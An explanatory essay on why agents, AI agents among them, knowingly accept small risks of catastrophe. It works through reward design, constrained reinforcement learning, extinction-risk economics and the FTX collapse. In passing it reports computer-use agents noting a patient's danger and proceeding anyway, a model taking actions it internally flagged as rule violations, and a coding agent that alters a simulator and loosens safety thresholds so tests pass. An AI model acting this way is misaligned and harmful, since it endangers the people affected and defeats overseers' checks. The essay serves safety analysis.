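# Agents That Knowingly Accept Small Risks of Catastrophe

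## What it means to accept a small risk of catastrophe knowingly

An agent knowingly accepts a small risk of catastrophe when it foresees that an action could end in disaster, judges the chance to be small, and acts anyway. The agent can be a person, a company, a government or an AI system that acts on its own. People have long taken such risks. Before setting off the first atomic bomb in 1945, for example, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The question of accepting such risks now also arises with AI agents that operate software controlling physical equipment.

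Suppose an AI agent that runs a power grid can test a change to the control software before installing it. The agent knows that skipping the test saves $20,000 and carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a blackout that costs $10 billion. What would make it skip the test?

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Skipping the test saves $20,000 but carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a blackout that costs $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $100,000. A risk-neutral agent chooses whatever has the highest expected amount of the thing it values, however widely the outcomes vary, so it runs the test if it counts the blackout at full cost. An informed agent that skips the test must therefore value the outcomes differently.

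The grid agent's goals may assign the blackout a smaller loss than it would actually cause. The loss that an agent's goals assign to a given harm is called its harm weight. If the grid agent's harm weight for the blackout is $1 billion, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and skipping looks worthwhile. Its goals may also overvalue the gain from skipping, for instance by treating a missed deadline as a $200,000 loss. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls extreme versions of these two errors "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping", though he doubts that AI systems will go so wrong that they accept the disempowerment of humanity. Harm weight and gain together determine the agent's break-even probability, the chance of disaster below which it proceeds and above which it refuses.

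An agent's attitude to risk also matters. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower expected value for a more certain result, so it might pay for the test even at odds of one in a million, where the expected loss is only $10,000. A risk-seeking agent could skip the test even after counting the full cost of the blackout.

Catastrophe here means a loss so large or irreversible that later gains cannot make up for it. The blackout qualifies because the utility would have to skip 500,000 tests, saving $20,000 each time, to recover the $10 billion, and it should expect five more blackouts over that many skipped tests. Ruin is a narrower term for a loss after which the agent can no longer act or bet. A $10 billion bill might ruin the utility while the AI agent continues to operate.

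*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a more formal definition. It starts from the baseline value, which is the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below the baseline, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic, so the paper adds a second reference point. This is the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences, such as a city in the computer game Minecraft after random blocks have replaced every building. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to the second value. In the paper's toy example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the second value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

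But the definition is based on expected performance. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing the whole gap and otherwise leaves the world at its baseline. Its expected performance drops by a hundred-thousandth of the gap, so η is 0.00001 and the gamble ranks close to the vase example. The definition suits an agent that reliably causes damage, but for an agent that gambles, "catastrophe" has to describe the outcome.

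### Three agents, one blackout

If the blackout happens, any of three kinds of agent could have caused it. An unaware agent's forecast never included the possibility. An indifferent agent foresaw the blackout but gave it no weight because its goals covered only costs and deadlines. An accepting agent, the subject here, foresaw the blackout, weighed it against the $20,000, and went ahead.

The logs might look identical in all three cases, but the agents can be distinguished by how they respond to a change in the odds. If the chance of a blackout rises to one in ten and each agent is told, the indifferent agent keeps skipping the test. The accepting agent stops skipping it, because a one-in-ten chance of a blackout outweighs $20,000 even if the agent heavily discounts the harm. The unaware agent now has the information it lacked, and its response shows which of the other two it resembles. Saying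 that an agent "weighs" a risk therefore need only mean that the size of the odds affects what it does, without implying anything about its inner life.

The three kinds of agent also need different remedies. Better forecasting helps the unaware agent, while the indifferent agent has to be made to give the harm some weight. The accepting agent already foresees the risk and gives the harm some weight, so its designers have to change that weight or how the agent treats risk.

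Criminal law has long used the word "recklessness" for the human version of this behavior. It means consciously disregarding a risk, and it ranks between carelessness and malice. AI safety has no equally settled category for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It caps the probability of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000 and divides that allowance equally between "scheming" by the AI and "mistake". An agent that knowingly accepts a small risk fits neither category well, since it hides nothing and its forecast is correct. It fits better under "accidental" as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the word, for harm that is unintended even though the system may have carried out its task effectively.

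Experiments can already distinguish agents that are aware of a danger from those that are not. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, in tasks where a fact about a person makes the final click dangerous. In one task, the agent books an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models never mentioned the fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs. With reasoning on, they often wrote down the conflict and went ahead anyway. One DeepSeek model did so in at least 81% of its harmful runs at its default setting, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in half of its harmful runs. This is good evidence that the models foresaw the danger, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the risk or were indifferent to it. Testing that would require a version of the task that varies the odds of harm. The written reasoning also may not be what causes the agent to click.

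Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model's internal activity often represented an unwanted action as a rule violation or a security risk while the model was taking it. Anthropic calls some of these actions "reckless", but explains in a footnote that the word does not generally imply anything about the model's internal risk assessment. Knowing that an action breaks a rule does not mean the model has estimated the possible consequences.

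### Would a competent agent make such a mistake?

A common objection is that an agent able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident. In 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed the idea of an AI that is superintelligent "yet strangely mechanical". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that an organization tries a system on less critical work first, and a system without common sense fails there. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be put in charge of a power grid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, also argue that an AI capable of doing so would not make clumsy mistakes. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they conclude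 that any visible disaster beforehand would probably come from a much dumber system.

All of these arguments are about blunders, but an agent that knowingly accepts the risk has not blundered. Greater competence improves its forecast, replacing "probably fine" with "1 in 100,000", and a very competent agent may get that number exactly right. Whether $20,000 is enough to justify the risk also depends on the weight the agent gives to the harm and its attitude to risk, and two agents with the same perfect forecast can differ on both. An agent with good forecasts that skips 100,000 tests at these odds will expect to cause about one blackout.

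The deployment version of the objection is also much weaker when catastrophe is very unlikely. In a trial with 1,000 skipped tests, the chance of seeing any blackout is about 1%, so evaluators who watch for disasters would almost certainly pass the agent. They would catch it if they watched for skipped tests instead, provided they know which tests matter and their employer will pay for every one.

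Thorstad defends a subtler form, on which competence includes moral understanding. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI would accept a horror it knew was certain to happen in order to reach its goal. But the grid example requires a much smaller failure. A risk-neutral agent will skip the test if its harm weight is under $2 billion, a fifth of the true cost, and an agent can be wrong by a factor of five while still regarding blackouts as very bad. Thorstad compares a well-behaved AI to a person who would not rob a bank but occasionally bends a scruple, and skipping one test at 1-in-100,000 odds looks much more like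 bending a scruple than robbing a bank.

The objection is partly right, because a competent agent finds safer routes to the same gain. It might rehearse the software change on a simulated copy of the grid for a few hundred dollars, or install it at one substation first. If such a route saves nearly as much and carries less risk, an agent with a substantial harm weight will take it. The question of acceptable odds therefore arises only when safety requires spending more money or time, or leaving a task undone. On any given task, a more capable agent should meet fewer such cases.

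However, an agent's tasks change as it becomes more capable. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released and also, probably, the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, seasoned guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places. The claim was relative to earlier models, and Anthropic (2026) describes the alignment risk of a successor, Claude Mythos 5, as "very low". Still, the mechanism is general. Skill lets an agent avoid some trade-offs between safety and gain, but it also leads people to give the agent work where the remaining trade-offs are larger.

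### When competence itself is the danger

A theorem from March 2026 goes further and attributes the catastrophe to high capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer who cannot write down everything people care about and so gives the agent a stand-in objective. The objective is consequentialist: it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The designer fixes it before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment thoroughly and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

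An agent that acts at random in this setting is fairly safe. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superbly capable robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between those two levels, and the theorem gives the amount of information about true human preferences that the stand-in must carry to stay above it:

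information needed (in bits) ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are, in this case the safety threshold and the value from skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal (plus half a standard deviation). D grows as good outcomes become rarer. It is divided by p because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be reachable, and the objective therefore has to specify roughly 1/p such outcomes as a contingency plan.

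How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for the arbitrary goal and p of one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, the size of a small file. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large figure for a software agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't use what it learns about how bad one blackout is to judge the next. In a second version of the theorem, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Language models seem to generalize about human values more broadly than that, which is much of Thorstad's case. The result also covers only objectives fixed at the start, so it leaves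 open what happens when people keep correcting the agent.

Even where the theorem holds, its agent differs from one that tolerates a small risk. The bad outcome, or something like it, scores highest for the theorem's agent, so greater skill makes the agent more likely to reach it. The accepting grid agent would rather avoid a blackout, and in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 it does. The two agents therefore need different remedies. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting their agent's capability by the right amount can yield better results than random behavior, because a weaker optimizer stays closer to what was already safe. Limiting the grid agent's capability might only make its forecasts worse. The weight it gives to a blackout needs correcting instead.

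Their own example, also set in a power grid, is a borderline case between the two problems. A coding agent earns reward for reducing the number of outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. If the reward only counts outages, a regional blackout counts as one. An agent could foresee that blackout, weigh it correctly by the terms of its reward, and accept a real chance of it to avoid a few dozen nuisance shutdowns.

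The agent in either grid need not want power. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes the passive damage of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown from the harm done by agents that work to gain and keep control, and considers the second more likely to lead to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith argues that an agent that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not fight the people who come to stop it. This limits the harm that an agent willing to accept a small risk of catastrophe can do, but only loosely if its operators have already given it control of a power grid.

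## Working out the odds at which an agent will proceed

The grid agent's choice depends on two amounts, both measured against the safe option of running the test. G is the gain from going ahead and L is the harm weight. If the chance of disaster is p, the gamble pays G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. A risk-neutral agent proceeds when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

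p* = G / (G + L)

With G at $20,000 and L at $10 billion, p* is about 2 in a million. The actual chance of a blackout is 10 in a million, so the agent runs the test. With the mistaken harm weight of $1 billion, the limit rises to about 20 in a million, so it skips the test. (Strictly, the utility keeps the $20,000 even if the lights go out, which makes the limit G/L. With a loss this large, the two formulas differ by two parts in a million.)

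The risk an agent will accept depends only on the ratio of G to L. Multiplying every reward and penalty by a thousand leaves that risk unchanged, but raising the reward for skipping from $20,000 to $40,000 nearly doubles it, to 4 in a million.

A large enough gain will therefore outweigh any finite penalty, even an enormous one that a designer meant as a prohibition. An agent that counts a blackout as a loss of the full $10 billion will still accept a 1% chance of one for a gain of about $101 million, and a 10% chance for about $1.1 billion.

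### Prices in published reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function therefore fixes G and L, even if its designer never worked out the odds they imply. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues worked out these odds for published research on self-driving cars. They compared a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. They could do the calculation for nine reward functions, seven of which scored a certain crash higher than staying parked.

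Knox and colleagues then converted break-even odds into kilometers per collision. In a made-up example, a 10 km trip earns 1 point and a crash loses 10. The break-even chance of a crash is then 1 in 11, or ten good trips for each crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, that is one collision every 105 km. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving would have been worthwhile for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and all were research prototypes. Still, the calculation takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem.

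Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty for crashing light. If it is too heavy, a car that still drives badly learns that its best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods require working out the true value. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the rewards by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

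### How a harm weight comes out too small

The simplest mistake is to penalize a disaster as if it were an ordinary error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a dozen driving papers that subtract a penalty if a collision occurs and nothing otherwise. A flat penalty treats a scraped bumper the same as a fatal crash. Setting the penalty at the average cost of a collision does not fix this. Suppose 999 collisions in 1,000 cost $5,000 and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $15,000, so an agent choosing between a crowded parking lot and a fast road would count the worst crash at less than a six-hundredth of its cost. One remedy in the review is to make the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact.

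Even scores meant to measure safety can have this problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small test environments, built at DeepMind, in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. In one of them, a box blocks the short route. The researchers' score, which the agent never sees, also deducts 10 points if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. An agent that does this and reaches the goal scores far better than one that stands still. These numbers suit a toy problem, but if a score for running a power grid had the same proportions, causing a blackout would lose the agent a fifth of the points it earns for finishing the job.

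A designer may also treat disaster as merely the end of an episode (one run of the task). In another of these environments, a robot crosses an island and breaks if it enters the water, which ends the episode without a penalty. The robot loses only the points it would otherwise have earned. Suppose the safe route takes 12 steps and a slippery shortcut takes 8. The shortcut is then worth taking if the chance of falling in at the first step is below about 9%. Leike and colleagues addressed this problem with a separate requirement that the robot never touch the water. If a blackout merely ended the grid agent's run, and the agent would otherwise have saved another $1 million, the harm weight would be $1 million. The agent would then accept a blackout risk of about 2%, ten thousand times the correct limit.

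Delay also reduces the weight an agent gives to a catastrophe. Most reinforcement learning agents discount the future, multiplying each later reward or cost by a fixed factor per step. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), all five methods discounted harm by a factor of 0.99 per step, which leaves 37% of the weight after 100 steps and 10% after 230. A $10 billion blackout that comes 230 steps after the skipped test therefore counts as $1 billion. The grid agent would switch to skipping the test at a delay of about 160 steps, or less than three hours if each step takes a minute. Discounting makes learning easier, and Knox and colleagues note that nearly all the driving papers used it for that reason, although the task itself didn't call for it. Designers make a mistake when they let a setting chosen for easier learning determine how much a delayed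 disaster matters.

Harm past the time horizon has no weight. If the grid agent's score covers only the spring, a software fault that appears on the first hot day of summer does not lower that score. With L at zero, p* is 1, and the agent will accept any odds. Leaving a kind of harm out of the reward function has the same effect.

These errors multiply. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at half the true loss, discounting halves it again, and the horizon covers only 40% of what remains. None of these errors looks outrageous alone, but together they reduce a $10 billion loss to a $1 billion penalty, which is enough to make the agent skip the test. Training can alter the penalty further.

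### Setting a limit and letting the price adjust

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a reward to maximize and sets a separate limit on unwanted outcomes. OpenAI's explanation of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, uses the example of a self-driving car. If the penalty for each collision is fixed, reckless driving can still be worthwhile when trips earn enough reward. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the penalty until the car meets it.

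The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. In the standard method, the agent maximizes

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

and the algorithm regularly updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit), but never below zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that, at any given moment, the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning on its reward minus λ times the cost. So λ is how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of harm. If the grid agent's cost is in dollars, a λ of 1 counts the blackout in full, and a λ of 0.1 counts only a tenth of it, which gives the mistaken $1 billion.

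Letting the penalty weight, λ, adjust during training can help a great deal. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), controllers with λ fixed at 0.1 or 0.2 accumulated large violations of operating limits. A controller with an adjustable λ also broke the limits early in training, when it closely followed demand for power. As λ rose, it learned to stay within the limits and follow demand when feasible.

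It is hard to choose the right fixed penalty per unit of harm, λ, in advance. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight simulated tasks, using 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 for each. They plotted the reward each agent earned against the harm it caused. The slope of that curve is the extra reward available for each extra unit of permitted harm, and it varied between tasks and along the curve for a single task. A penalty that works for one limit on harm may therefore be badly wrong for another.

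Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that stated limits make developers more accountable. A developer can lower a penalty and call it routine tuning, but loosening a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. They also give a simple mathematical problem in which no fixed penalty works, because any value below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the limit and any value above 1 leads to one that is needlessly cautious.

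However, the limit usually applies to average cost, which can still allow rare disasters. An agent that risks a blackout by skipping every test costs the utility an average of $100,000 per software change. An agent that never risks a blackout but does $100,000 of minor damage with every change has the same average cost. Both meet a $100,000 cap on average cost, but a cap on the probability of a blackout could rule out only the first.

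*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Safe RLHF, a method of training language models that caps the average harmfulness of their answers. The paper's alternative compares the model's whole range of outcomes with a reference model's, and can put extra weight on the worst ones. It produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF in the paper's tests. But it estimates the range from sampled answers, and a sample of a few thousand will usually miss a 1-in-100,000 disaster.

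The same gap appears when the average runs over time. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average cost of its method meets the limit, provided λ grows slowly enough, but the proof doesn't bound how many individual episodes exceed it. The paper also constructs a case in which the agent fails to predict the cost of an unsafe action. In that case λ rises forever and the agent stays unsafe, because raising λ only increases the penalty on costs the agent predicts.

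### Making the penalty infinite

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed penalty to average harm above a limit. Under its theorem, the penalty must be at least the maximum reward divided by ε to guarantee that the excess is no more than ε. Halving the permitted excess therefore doubles the required penalty, and no finite penalty meets the condition for an excess of zero. In practice, the paper uses a moderate penalty and relies on experiments to show that it is enough.

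If L is infinite, p* is zero and the agent refuses any action that could cause a blackout. But running the test has some chance of causing one, perhaps 1 in 100 million, and so does leaving the old software in place. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so every option has an expected value of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because a power grid needs someone or something to run it.

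*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem. Its controllers had to keep a building within comfort bounds, with a limit of zero on violations. No policy could meet that limit, because a run could begin with the building already outside the bounds. In all ten runs, λ rose to its ceiling of 100, fifty times the largest fixed weight in the same study, and would have kept rising without the ceiling. These controllers violated the bounds less than those trained with the largest fixed weight, but used more energy.

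A designer can avoid the paralysis by having the agent compare options by their probability of disaster first and consider anything else only to break ties. But exact ties almost never happen, so this agent would spend $1 billion to lower the chance of a blackout from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100 million, a reduction worth $10 in expected value. Forecasts are also least reliable for probabilities this small, so forecast errors would often determine what the agent did.

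### Pricing small risks of death

People also act as if their own deaths carried a finite penalty. They drive to work, and some take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Economists summarize such choices as the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values in that general range to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Without such a figure, an agency couldn't decide when to stop spending on one hazard and start on the next.

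The same method lets a designer include deaths in the harm weight. If the $10 billion covers only economic damage and the blackout would also kill 200 people, their deaths add $2 billion, and the grid agent's limit falls from 2.0 to about 1.7 in a million.

I think this is a good defense of finite penalties for the grid agent, but it only covers small risks to each person. The $10 million figure doesn't imply that people would accept certain death for that amount, and few would. It is even less informative about the death of everyone, because it comes from people who expect the rest of the world to carry on. Multiplying it by 8 billion people also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The total is $80 quadrillion, or roughly 700 years of world output, and it would justify a 1-in-80,000 chance of extinction for a gain of $1 trillion.

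### When the loss is everyone

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure the loss in welfare instead of dollars. They imagine a planner who acts for humanity and must decide whether to develop AI that takes over the running of the economy. If it goes well, growth rises from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero from then on. Write W₀ for total future welfare without the AI and W₁ for total future welfare if the AI works. The gain is W₁ − W₀ and the loss is W₀, so the break-even formula becomes

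p* = (W₁ − W₀) / W₁

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The welfare from consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ measures risk aversion, and the formula becomes log C when θ is 1. The table gives the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept, with future welfare discounted at 3% a year.

| Risk aversion (θ) | AI brings 5% growth | AI brings 30% growth |
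|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so a rich enough future can outweigh a large chance of extinction. When θ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, so people who are already well off have little left to gain. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. When θ is 0.7, the fast-growing future has infinite welfare and the planner accepts almost any gamble to reach it, so the result is as unhelpful as the one an infinite penalty gives.

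They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. Even with θ at 1, a lenient assumption, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because with 30% growth the remaining eighth would pass today's level within seven years. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25%. With θ above 1, the planner would either decline to build the AI or give up almost everything to make it safe.

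I trust the direction of these results more than the numbers. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's attitude to risk may not be the right guide for humanity's. The numbers also depend on the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If they consumed 50 times that level, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

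The ceiling on welfare limits the risk that any gain can justify. With θ at 1.5 and Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, even unlimited growth would not justify more than about a 0.36% chance of extinction. A designer can set a similar limit for the grid agent by capping the gain it may count from any one decision. With a cap of $1 million and a harm weight of $10 billion, the agent would not accept more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a blackout, however large the gain.

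## Checking whether repeated bets end in ruin

The break-even probability applies to a single decision. An agent that faces many decisions can be almost certain to end up with nothing, even if every bet it accepts has a positive expected value.

Suppose a gambler stakes everything, each round, on a coin that comes up heads 51% of the time. Heads doubles the gambler's money and tails loses all of it. Each round multiplies the expected holding by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after 100 rounds it is 1.02^100, or about 7 times the starting amount. But the chance of having any money left is the chance of 100 heads in a row, which is 0.51^100, or about 6 in 10^30. The average is still 7 times the starting amount because a gambler that lucky would hold more than 10^30 times the starting amount. If all 8 billion people on Earth played separately, the expected number with any money left after 34 rounds would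 be less than one.

For a risk-neutral gambler, staking the whole sum again is always worth 2% more than keeping it, no matter how many rounds the gambler has won. Any plan to stop after a set number of rounds therefore has a lower expected value than a plan to play one more. But never stopping is the worst plan, because it leads to zero with probability one. The gambler therefore has no best plan unless something else ends the game.

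### How much to stake

Smaller bets change the result. Suppose the gambler has $100 and bets $1 a round on the same coin. Mathematicians call the question of whether such a player ever reaches zero the gambler's ruin problem. Let q be the chance of winning a bet, p the chance of losing it, and r the chance that the gambler's money ever falls $1 below its current level. If the first bet loses, that has already happened. If it wins, the money now has to fall by $2, which means falling by $1 twice, with probability r × r. So

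r = p + q × r²

This has two solutions, r = 1 and r = p/q, and the smaller one applies when the coin favors the gambler. Going broke from n dollars means falling by $1 n times, which gives

chance of ruin = (p/q)^n

For this coin, p/q is about 0.96. A gambler who starts with $1 has a 96% chance of eventually going broke, one who starts with $10 has a 67% chance, and one who starts with $100 has a 1.8% chance. If the coin is fair or worse, r is 1, and a gambler who never stops is certain to go broke from any starting amount.

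Bets of $1 are fairly safe but earn only two cents a round on average, however rich the gambler becomes. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what fraction of the total to stake so that the money grows as fast as possible in the long run. A gambler who stakes a fraction f every time, and has W wins and L losses, ends up with

starting amount × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

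Over a long series, a share q of the bets win and a share p lose. The logarithm of the gambler's money therefore grows on each bet by an average of

q × log(1 + f) + p × log(1 − f)

Growth is fastest when a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses. That happens when q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), so f = q − p. For the 51/49 coin, the Kelly stake is 2%.

The table shows the result of 1,000 bets. Half of all gamblers do better than the median and half do worse.

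| Share staked each time | Expected holding | Median holding |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | 1.5 times the start | 1.2 times the start |
| 4% | 2.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 0.05 times |
| Everything | 400 million times | nothing |

The typical gambler's money stops growing when they bet twice the Kelly stake. If they bet five times the Kelly stake, they lose 95% of their money, even though every bet was favorable.

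Kelly also described a case in which a gambler should maximize expected winnings. If his wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, a loss doesn't shrink the next week's stake. The grid agent's savings work the same way, since each skipped test saves $20,000 whatever happened before. If the utility can survive a $10 billion blackout, its gains and losses will come close to the expected amounts over enough decisions.

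The St Petersburg game is an older puzzle about expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth instead (*The Kelly Criterion*, Stanford web page). An agent that values the logarithm of the payout would pay up to $4.

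### Double or nothing with the world

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a January 2022 interview that he would accept this kind of bet on a much larger scale (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, and felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society.

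Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said that the second Earth would have to be somewhere humanity wouldn't have settled anyway, and that nobody could really know those were the odds, but he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence", he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." The probability of that outcome after 100 rounds is the same 6 in 10^30.

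Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave similar testimony at his trial in 2023. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024) quotes her as saying that he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. She also said that he called himself "truly risk neutral" (Guzman, 2024, *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*). Ellison testified under a cooperation agreement with prosecutors, which gave her a motive to please them, but the Cowen interview, which took place before anything had gone wrong, supports her account.

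### How much of the collapse was fraud

FTX held its customers' money and promised not to use it. Bankman-Fried had FTX's code changed so that Alameda could withdraw without limit, and Alameda spent customers' deposits.

The clearest case of an informed gamble came in the fall of 2021, when Bankman-Fried asked Ellison what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments, which are hard to sell quickly. Alameda financed itself with loans that lenders could recall at any time. Ellison calculated that, without the cryptocurrencies tied to FTX, Alameda's debts exceeded its assets by $2.7 billion. If the market fell and lenders recalled the loans, Alameda could repay them only with billions of dollars of customers' money. She told him the investments were too risky, but he made them anyway.

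The market fell in 2022 and Alameda's lenders recalled their loans. Alameda repaid about $6.5 billion, almost 70% of it with customers' money. In November a news site published one of Alameda's balance sheets, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw. Bankman-Fried tweeted "FTX is fine. Assets are fine", hours after telling colleagues that FTX had $3.9 billion to cover $12 billion of deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy four days later.

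At trial, Bankman-Fried argued that he had been unaware of the danger. He testified that he learned only in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion and that he believed Alameda's assets could cover the debt. He called the lack of a risk team his biggest mistake. White, in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* (2024), reports that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that Bankman-Fried had lied about when he learned of the debt. Ellison's analysis also makes ignorance hard to believe, because Bankman-Fried had asked about almost exactly the events that followed.

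The crime, however, did not depend on how the bets turned out. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction, explains that Bankman-Fried defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return it. Some of the investments did well, and a stake in the AI company Anthropic helped substantially to repay customers (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, 2026). Kaplan gave him no credit for this, comparing it to a thief betting stolen money in Las Vegas and winning.

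Fraud also largely explains who lost money. If Alameda had not taken the deposits, the recall of its loans in 2022 would have left its lenders roughly $4.5 billion short, and FTX's customers would still have had their money. Risk neutrality alone does not imply that Alameda should have taken the deposits. An agent that counted customers' losses in full would have had to compare them with the expected profits, and the weight it gave those losses would have mattered as much as its attitude to risk.

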